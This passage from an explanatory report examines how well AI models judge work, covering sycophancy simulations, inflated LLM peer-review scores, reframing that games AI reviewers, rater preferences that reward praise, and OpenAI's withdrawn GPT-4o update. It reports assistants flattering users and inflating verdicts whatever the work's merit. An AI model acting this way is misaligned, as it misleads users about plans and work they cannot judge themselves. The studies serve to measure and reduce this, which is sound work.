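Real scales have an upper limit, which brings compression back. Kartik and colleagues note that with a limit, the adviser can reveal the exact quality only up to some point below the top. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, reaches a similar result for an adviser who has a disincentive to lie. However strong the disincentive, he still exaggerates and gives some of the best cases the same highest messages, so a 9 or 10 from him is inflated and doesn't show exactly how good the work is.

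### Advisers that agree with the user

In all these models the adviser leans the same way for everyone. A sycophantic assistant leans towards whatever each user believes, which is harder to correct for. If it would agree with a user whether or not her plan was sound, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells her nothing about the plan, but she may still treat it as evidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this over conversations of 100 rounds. In each round the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever evidence, true or made up, best supports that opinion. The user updates by Bayes' rule, as if the chatbot were impartial.

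In the simulation, each piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely under one answer as under the other. A user who starts at even odds therefore needs 12 supporting replies in a row to become more than 99% certain. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became that certain of the false answer. Even when it was sycophantic only 10% of the time, this happened more often than with an impartial chatbot.

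Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since the chatbot could still select convenient truths. Warning users also helped, because they then inferred from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. They could detect a very sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one still misled more of them than an impartial one did. When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias. These results come from simulations with parameters chosen for convenience, and the simulated conversations ran for 100 rounds on one question, much longer than a single request to judge a plan.

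Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by algebra. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, and she takes them for independent evidence, she grows more confident but no closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the chatbot showed them random examples that fitted it, compared with 5.9% when they used an unmodified GPT-5.1. More people dropped out of the group with random examples, which may exaggerate the gap. The unmodified chatbot may also have chosen tidy sequences such as 8, 10, 12 out of habit rather than to please the user.

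A verdict can also carry information and still be of no use. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that gains when the user engages with it, and a user who engages only if she thinks it likely enough to be good for her. In the bakery example, suppose the owner will go ahead only if there is at least a 50% chance that her plan is sound. An assistant designed to get as many owners as possible to go ahead would praise all the sound plans and 43% of the unsound ones, persuading 60% of owners overall. Its praise would raise the chance that her plan is sound from 30% to 50%. At 50%, going ahead and staying out are equally good for her, so on average she gains nothing from the information.

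There is also evidence that sycophantic advice can help. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings on average and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

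A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had a weaker moderating effect, so the flattery did make a difference. The most likely explanation is that the conversations also contained facts and counterarguments that participants had overlooked, which helped more than the flattery hurt. The woman with the bakery plan could benefit in the same way from an assistant that called her plan "promising" but also mentioned the supermarket at the end of her street.

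## How well assistants' judgements track quality

It is hard to find out whether a worse bakery plan would have received a more critical reply, but researchers have tested this with other kinds of work. They ask an assistant to judge work that experts have already judged, then compare the verdicts. The assistant usually gets a neutral instruction, and no author is in the conversation hoping for praise. These tests therefore provide little evidence about sycophancy, and they probably show assistants at their fairest.

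Much of this evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. Three or four reviewers usually score each submission on a ten-point scale. The organisers then reject it or accept it as a poster or, in a few cases, an oral presentation. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can check how an assistant judges bad papers.

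A scientific paper is easier to judge than a bakery plan in at least one respect. Researchers can paste a conference's reviewing guidelines into the request, while the woman with the plan has no similar guidelines to include.

### Scores for good papers and bad ones

In the clearest failure, the models scored weak and strong papers almost the same. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

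The assistants overrated the clear rejections by about 3.7 points and the clear accepts by only about 0.3. Such a score would be fairly accurate for a user with a good paper but would badly mislead a user with a bad one, and a lay user can't tell which of the two she is.

Letting the models see the papers' figures made the scores higher but not more useful. Qwen2.5-VL gave its highest average, 8.1, to a group of papers that human reviewers had scored 5.6. Alharbi also had Qwen2.5-VL make the final decisions as an editor. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6. Because the models' average scores were above 7, that rule would accept nearly every paper.

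Both models were well over a year old when the study appeared. So was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tested on papers from 2025. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought the paper was.

Some later models do better. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, in the versions the reviewers saw. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on 64 papers from 2024 and 2025. The table gives average scores, with gaps calculated before rounding.

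| Study | Who scored | Rejected papers | Accepted papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | Human reviewers | 3.65 | 5.18 | 1.53 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 8.03 | 8.00 | −0.03 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 7.86 | 7.95 | 0.09 |
| | GPT-5 | 6.41 | 7.29 | 0.87 |
| Yang and colleagues | Human reviewers | 4.67 | 6.41 | 1.74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.14 | 6.08 | 0.94 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 6.31 | 0.94 |
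| | GPT-5-mini | 5.26 | 6.43 | 1.17 |

GPT-5 inflated its scores by about 2.5 points on average, but the scores still distinguished the two groups. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL inflated their scores more, and those scores did little or nothing to distinguish the groups.

Both studies also report the correlation between each model's scores and the human reviewers' average scores for the papers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-5, between 0.58 and 0.61 for the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL.

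If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the assistant and the reviewers will put two randomly chosen papers in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate depends on the mix of papers, since it is much easier to tell a 3 from an 8 than a 5 from a 6. Yang and colleagues found weaker agreement in a sample closer to the natural mix, which has more middling papers, and most business plans are probably middling too.

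Reviews of older papers are public, so a recent model may also have been trained on the reviews it is tested against. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 for this reason. The risk is smaller for ICLR 2026, whose papers and reviews are more recent, so GPT-5's result there deserves somewhat more weight.

Assistants differ even more in how generously they score than in how well they distinguish better work from worse. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On papers from ICLR 2025, Llama-3.3-70B's scores averaged 1.81 points above the human reviewers', while GPT-5.4's averaged 0.54 points below. A user who had learned to subtract two points from Llama's scores would therefore be wrong to do the same with GPT-5.4's.

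The same model can be lenient at one task and harsh at another. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It accepted only 44, whereas the conference had accepted 107. All 44 were among the 107, so GPT-4o's acceptances were very informative, though it had the human reviewers' judgements to work from.

### Accepted, but how good?

The newest models in these peer-review tests separate accepted from rejected papers fairly well but struggle with finer distinctions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, with 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals on similar topics. Each of three models reviewed every paper once, with identical instructions and no web access. The table gives the median scores.

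| Who scored | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably scored orals higher than posters. Orals are a rare distinction at ICLR, earned by only 224 of the 13,718 papers in the records that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez collected. So the models could help an author judge whether her paper is good enough to be accepted, but not whether it is outstanding.

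The study's published test statistics match a sample of 150 papers, not 300. If 150 is right, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% with Gemini, counting ties as half. The figure for the average human score is 92%, but it is bound to be high because the organisers saw those scores before deciding which papers to accept.

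The models may also have had an advantage because the public copy of an accepted paper is normally the final version, which the authors have improved after reading the reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove notices of the decision from their copies, which suggests that many were final versions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fichtl and colleagues used the original submissions and GPT-5 still separated the two groups.

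### When the experts disagree

These tests all use the reviewers' average as the right answer, but reviewers disagree, which limits how well any assistant can score.

Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent. Let ρ be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from the papers themselves. The reliability of an average over k reviewers is then

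kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation with that average of only the square root of this number.

The figures from Fichtl and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far reviewers agreed. Single scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, and each paper had 3.8 reviews on average. The standard deviation of the papers' averages would also have been 1.9 if reviewers had agreed perfectly, and about 1 if they had agreed only by chance. It works out at about 1.25, closer to chance. This puts ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, at about 0.23 and the reliability of the average at about 0.53. Even a perfect judge could therefore expect a correlation of at most about 0.73 with the average score.

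GPT-5's 0.62 looks better against that limit. It also compares well with a single human reviewer, whose scores would, by the same arithmetic, have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the average of the other reviewers' scores. A possible reason is that a single reviewer has individual tastes, while a model that has learned from many people's writing may be closer to the average taste.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 papers, and GPT-5's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.77. The deviations may also not be independent. If most reviewers overrate papers on fashionable topics, an assistant that does the same will agree with them more closely than a perfect judge would.

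Reviewers also notice different things. Fichtl and colleagues split the reviews into separate criticisms and found that a single ICLR reviewer raised only 27% of the criticisms in a paper's human reviews. At *Nature Communications*, a scientific journal, the figure was 14%. If an assistant makes a criticism that no reviewer made, comparing it with their reviews can't show whether the assistant invented a fault or found one that they all missed.

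This makes a low correlation hard to interpret on its own. The assistant may be a poor judge, or the experts may not share a standard for it to match, as with several qualities of the AI-generated product ideas discussed earlier. A flat set of scores is easier to interpret. When a model gives both clear rejections and clear accepts a 7, disagreement among the experts can't explain this, because their average verdicts differed most between those two groups of papers.

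### Counselling sessions and a legal examination

Peer review is unusual work, and the results might not carry over to other tasks. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI models playing both counsellor and client. Eight to ten experts from a pool of fifteen counselling experts rated each transcript on scales from 1 to 5. In June and July 2026, the models rated each transcript three times on the same scales.

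All four models overrated the overall quality of the sessions:

| Model | Overall quality, compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 |
| Fable 5 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 |

These differences are large for a scale that spans only four points. The experts' average was just under 3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 4.88, which leaves almost no room to score a better session higher. The inflation also varied with the kind of session, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it.

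Claude Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts' ratings of how well the counsellor worked in partnership with the client and how well he drew out the client's own reasons to change. But its overall ratings of the sessions were more than a point too high, and people usually ask for an overall rating.

Consistency was a poor sign of accuracy. Kiuchi and colleagues measured how well a model's repeated ratings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 depending on the model and the quality it was rating, and consistent ratings were not always close to the experts'. A user who asks an assistant three times and gets an 8 each time learns that its ratings are consistent, but not whether they are accurate.

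The experts were also an imperfect reference. Kiuchi and colleagues didn't train them to apply the scales in the same way, and call their average a professional comparison rather than an error-free standard. Training might not have fully solved this, since in earlier studies they cite, raters with about 40 hours of training still agreed only fairly well on some of these qualities. The study covered 18 sessions, so its results support a claim about inflation much better than a ranking of the four models.

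An examination has a firmer standard, because an official committee sets and applies a pass mark. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The examination has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

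The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues also had a language model assess the written answers, and its assessments often diverged from the committee's, even though their method gives the assessing model a reference answer to compare against, which the woman with the bakery plan can't provide. Results from a few models on one examination aren't enough to establish how often such assessments go wrong. But Karp and colleagues describe faults in the written judgments, such as wrongly cited provisions and weak argument, that a lay reader could easily miss in a fluent text.

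### Changing the work to see whether the score changes

A correlation can also mislead because strong papers tend to be well written, with confident introductions and tidy lists of contributions. An assistant that responded only to those features would still agree with the reviewers fairly often, without having judged the research. Researchers can find out what an assistant responds to by changing one aspect of a work and leaving the rest the same.

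Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers. In one type, the abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. In another, the text had accuracy falling as a network got deeper, while the tables showed it rising. The contradicting evidence stayed in the paper, so a careful reader could have found each error.

The two models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check the numbers and figures against each other raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any reversed trends. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received.

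One weakness of the setup is that Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged which errors the reviews had found. An author rechecked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92% of them. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Newer ones may catch many more errors, so the 12.1% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, used an automated system to rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and similar passages of papers without changing the data, figures, equations or results. The system revised each paper in response to the reviewing model's comments and resubmitted it, for up to eight rounds.

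Rewriting raised scores by 1.47 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini, an average of 1.21. About three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. The average gain was about as large as the gap between accepted and rejected papers in the other sample, where the same models scored accepted papers 0.94 to 1.17 points higher. Chance doesn't explain the gains, because a model's repeated scores for an unchanged paper typically differed by less than 0.3.

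Most of the gain in scores came from reframing, and much less came from local polishing and neater tables. One paper had tested its method on only two datasets, and the model's first review criticised this. The revision described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the next review repeated the phrase as a strength and softened the criticism. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6, although it still used the same two datasets.

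Ordinary authors will rarely gain this much, since the system was designed to find whatever raised the score. On a smaller set of papers, a single complete rewrite raised the score by only 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Clearer framing also improves a paper up to a point, and it may well sway human reviewers too. When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, the system usually stalled at a score of around 5.0 to 5.5, so the models did give some weight to substance.

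Removing words such as "modest" and "preliminary" was one of the effective revisions. Suppose one owner honestly describes her forecast of 180 customers a day as a guess, and another gives the same figure without qualification. The first plan is more useful to a lender, but the second may well get the higher score.

### Text that a model wrote

The woman might also ask the assistant to write her plan and then score it. If assistants favour text that an assistant wrote, this could raise the score without improving the bakery.

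Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found signs that AI reviewers prefer machine-written papers. They took 100 human-written papers and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek model then reviewed both sets. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human one in 26%, with ties in the rest. At a cut-off score of 6, the reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Other models used as reviewers showed the same pattern.

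In one important sense, the machine-written papers didn't deserve to be rated above papers with real results, because their own results were made up. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the system that wrote the papers predicted what the results would be.

Human judges tended to disagree with the model, preferring the human paper in 56.7% of the comparisons and the machine-written one in 33.3%. But Li and colleagues had chosen the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the model's scores. The model is likely to be wrong most often where those gaps are largest, so judges would probably have disagreed with it less on an ordinary set of pairs.

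In the polishing experiment, a model rephrased 40% of a human-written paper's text and kept the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a small increase that comes from the wording alone.

Sharma and colleagues present opposing evidence from more than 125,000 paper-review pairs at three conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews people had written with a model's help. At first, reviewers who used a model seemed to prefer model-assisted papers. They scored those papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but human-written papers only 0.25 points higher.

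Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced the extra kindness to model-assisted papers from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which could have been chance. The study favours the explanation that reviewers who used a model were kinder to weak papers in general, and that model-assisted papers were more often weak.

An assistant that compresses its scores into a narrow range can appear to favour model-assisted papers even if it treats all papers alike. If it gives every paper a 6.5, it overrates a paper that deserves a 4 by 2.5 points and one that deserves a 6 by only half a point. If model-assisted papers deserve a 4 more often than other papers do, the assistant will overrate them more on average.

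The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues tested papers written entirely by a model, while those in the conference data had usually had some help with the wording. The conference results also don't rule out a modest preference. For instance, the highest quality group included only 29 model-assisted papers, and the estimated preference there, 0.37 points, was too uncertain to count as a finding. On balance, a preference for a model's way of writing probably exists but is smaller than the 66% suggests. A user who asks an assistant to score a plan it wrote should still discount the score a little.

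### Experts' verdicts and what happens later

Nearly all of these tests measure whether an assistant agrees with experts. The woman with the bakery plan may care more about whether the shop will survive, and an assistant could agree with experts but predict survival badly, or the reverse.

Suppose an assistant's scores for business plans have a correlation of 0.6 with experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how the businesses later fare. If the assistant's scores contain no information about success beyond what is in the experts' scores, their correlation with success is the product, 0.18. The assistant would then put two plans in the right order about 56% of the time.

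It might do better or worse than that. In general, if a is the assistant's correlation with the experts and b is theirs with success, the assistant's own correlation with success lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If an assistant's ratings have a correlation of a = 0.6 with experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings have a correlation of b = 0.3 with success, then the correlation between the assistant's ratings and success can be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94. Agreement with experts is therefore very weak evidence that an assistant can predict success when the experts forecast poorly. It is much stronger evidence when they forecast well. If b is 0.9 and a is still 0.6, the lowest possible correlation is 0.19.

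Business outcomes are also an imperfect test of an assistant's judgements. Luck affects them, so a study needs many businesses to average it out. Plans that nobody carried out have no outcomes, and those plans are probably worse than the rest. If the businesses opened some years ago, the assistant may have read in training which ones succeeded. A fair test would need to follow new businesses for several years, and by then newer models would have replaced the assistant.

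Acceptance at a conference is partly an outcome and partly an expert judgement. Authors care about it, but experts decide it after reading other experts' scores. It doesn't measure a paper's lasting value.

The right test of an assistant's judgement depends on what the user wants to know. If a woman opening a shop needs to know whether a bank will lend her £60,000, the lender's opinion decides the outcome, so the test is how well the assistant agrees with lenders. If she already has the money and wants to know whether the shop will last three years, an assistant that agrees perfectly with lenders could still give her a poor forecast.

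### What a rough signal is worth

Assistants' verdicts have some value. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several others could tell better papers from worse ones, but only roughly. Without an assistant, someone with no expert to ask often has only her own guess or the opinion of a friend who knows no more than she does.

Suppose an assistant judged bakery plans as well as GPT-5.4 apparently judged papers, so that a sound plan outscored an unsound one 79% of the time. If the scores for sound and unsound plans follow bell curves of equal width, and she counts any score above the midpoint between the two averages as favourable, about 71% of sound plans and 29% of unsound ones will get a favourable verdict. A sound plan is then about 2.5 times as likely as an unsound one to get a favourable verdict. If 30% of plans like hers are sound, a favourable verdict raises the chance that hers is sound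 to about 51%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 15%. A favourable verdict from the imaginary assistant that called nearly every plan "promising" could raise it only to 34%.

This gain is enough to justify a second look at a plan that scores badly, but much too small to justify a £60,000 loan based on a good score. It may also be overstated, because it assumes that assistants are as good at judging bakery plans as they are at judging machine learning papers.

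A user would also have to know where the assistant's midpoint is. In the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave accepted papers a 6, while Gemini typically gave a 6 to rejected ones. Researchers can find the midpoint by comparing hundreds of scores, but the user has only one.

The comments that come with a score may be more useful to a user than the score itself. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 raised 46% of the human criticisms rated essential but only 12% of the minor ones. Still, the faults that models emphasise sometimes differ from those that experts do. The models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods more often than human reviewers did, and the computing power a method needed less often. In the twelve-model comparison by Li and colleagues, nearly all the models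 devoted less of their criticism to unclear writing than human reviewers did.

GPT-5's reviews were also long, with a median of 36 separate points compared with 11 in human reviews. A lay user would have to work through all of them, without an expert's ability to skim for the few that matter.

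## Praise that depends on who is asking

The woman with the bakery plan is unlikely to ask for a verdict as neutrally as the researchers in those tests did. If she mentions that she has dreamed of the shop for ten years, the assistant may give her plan a higher score.

Praise that depends on who is asking does more damage than adding the same bonus to everyone's score. Suppose an assistant adds two points for an enthusiastic owner and none for a hesitant one. If the enthusiast's plan deserves a 6 and the other deserves a 7, the worse plan gets an 8 and the better one gets a 7. Subtracting a fixed amount from both scores won't correct the ranking.

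### Praise, agreement, comfort and tact

A simple test for sycophancy is to submit the same piece of work with different remarks from the user and compare the replies. If the verdict shifts towards what the user wants, and the remarks contained no evidence about the work, the assistant is sycophantic.

Agreeing with a false claim and giving undeserved praise are different faults. An assistant may correct a user's claim that bakeries don't need a food safety inspection and still call her bakery plan brilliant. Ye and colleagues, who reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy, cite evidence that agreement and praise are separable inside models, so researchers can adjust one without the other. Of those papers, 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims and only 12 covered open praise for the user's abilities, character or work, so an assistant could do well on most published tests of sycophancy and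 still flatter people.

An assistant can comfort a user without giving a verdict. "It's natural to be nervous about borrowing this much" evaluates neither the user nor her plan. Tact affects how a verdict is worded. "The forecast needs more support" and "the forecast is a fantasy" can express the same low opinion, and an experienced business owner would probably recognize it in both, but a lay user may take the first to mean that she should add a paragraph.

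Most of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they disagreed about softened feedback and avoided criticism. For a lay user, the label matters less than whether gentler wording leaves her with a higher opinion of the plan than blunter wording would have. If it does, it has changed the verdict she receives.

### The same poem, liked and disliked

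Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then asked again, adding "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or "I did not write the poem". They used GPT-4 to compare each new comment with the original one.

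The assistants' comments were often more positive if the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative if the user disliked it. The maths solutions are the clearest example, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the user likes it.

The measure is how often a comment became more positive, so a shift from "good" to "very good" counts the same as a shift from "poor" to "superb". The models are also long out of date, so the experiment shows that the problem existed in 2023 but gives little idea of how large it is now.

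### How approval can become praise

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues suspected this was part of the cause. The grading model described earlier, which learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies, is called a preference model.

Praise can enter through those choices. Suppose two reviews of a bakery plan differ only in warmth, and raters choose the warmer one 60% of the time. In a common form of preference model, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

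1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. To predict 60%, the model has to score the warmer review about 0.4 higher. Training the assistant to earn high scores then favours warmth whenever other things are equal, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant.

Reviews often differ in more than warmth. If the warmer review is wrong and raters notice, its score should fall by more than 0.4. Raters are therefore most likely to reward empty praise in subjects where they are lay users themselves.

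Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters prefer replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 label the replies on 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. The raters also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the preference model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so optimising against a preference model doesn't automatically make replies more sycophantic.

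Newer evidence further weakens the simple account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three human preference datasets by how much they validated the user. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was more validating in 35.5% of pairs, less validating in 24.9% and equally validating in the rest. Excluding ties, raters chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time. The figure was the same for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, but only about 52% for Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

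Much of this preference was reasonable, because it appeared where the user was right, but some of it wasn't. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating reply over the less validating one by a margin of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment the margin was −2.3 points. For unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and work, which are perhaps the closest to "my plan is good", the margins were 8.6 points in the Anthropic data, 7.9 in Chatbot Arena and −1.5 in Community Alignment. So whether approval rewards flattery depends a good deal on whom the developers ask and how.

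Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested two other possible causes. One was the instructions given to an AI grader, which may lead it to reward agreement if they stress "supportiveness" or "empathy". They trained a small Llama model using a grader with such instructions, and again using a grader whose instructions played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the instructions that stressed these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and some randomly chosen values increased such agreement while others reduced it, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it is typical.

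The other cause operates after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Many assistants now keep notes on their users from earlier conversations. If the woman told her assistant in March that the bakery was her life's ambition, that remark could affect her score in June even if she asks about the plan neutrally.

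### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known public case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea users proposed, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

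In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had included a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company could repeat the training to test it.

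A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an evaluation, but it is a poor measure of whether the evaluation is right. The person who gives it is usually the one whose plan the assistant has just judged. She asked because she couldn't judge the plan herself, and she responds within seconds, long before the plan has been tried.

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable figures. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests.

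### Measuring too much praise

A test for excessive praise has to specify how much praise is warranted. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called SyPr, which compares the praise in a reply with the praise that the work and its author warrant.

The first quantity, P, is observed praise. A language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence, marks each piece of praise and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. It keeps separate totals for praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") and the outcome ("that's a strong argument").

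Warranted praise, W, depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and on the quality one would expect from that person, E. Both run from 0 to 1. For each type of praise,

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Warranted praise therefore grows as the work exceeds expectations, up to a ceiling of α. The final score adds up the excess over the three types, with a weight λ for each:

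SyPr = sum of λ × max(0, P − W)

This example uses one type of praise and the illustrative values α = 2, β₀ = −1, β₁ = 4 and λ = 1. Two users submit the same bakery plan, which has quality 0.5, and receive the same 1 unit of praise. For a beginner with an expected quality of 0.2, warranted praise is 1.1, so there is no excess. For an experienced restaurateur with an expected quality of 0.8, warranted praise is 0.2, so the excess is 0.8.

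Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the real values to 1,000 replies that two of them had labelled as containing excessive praise or not. They then tested the measure, SyPr, on labelled replies they had held back. SyPr scored a reply labelled excessive higher than one labelled not excessive about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4, asked to judge the replies directly, did so 70% of the time.

In a harder test, SyPr was compared with two schoolteachers who knew nothing about the measure. It ordered the pairs as they did about 84% of the time. People recognise excessive praise but differ on when praise becomes excessive. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their average agreement with the researchers was 0.45.

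The researchers then applied the measure to four models. The user offered a contribution in every test conversation and added "What do you think?" in half of them. The table gives the share of replies with sycophantic praise.

| Model | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 12.0% |
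| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% |

Asking for an opinion increased excessive praise in all four models, which makes their answers less useful to anyone who wants an evaluation. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question may read as a request for reassurance.

The table doesn't support a ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude. The overall rate is the average of the two conditions for the other three models but not for GPT-5.4, whose average would be about 11%, slightly below Claude's 12%. The human raters, working from a smaller set, found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's.

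The subject mattered far more than the choice between those two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic praise in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Human labels put GPT-5.4 at 49.6% for moral reasoning and 1.0% for chemistry, so the formula didn't create the contrast. In one example, a user posing as a therapist gave a shallow reason why it is good to be a doctor, and Claude said most people would not reach that answer naturally.

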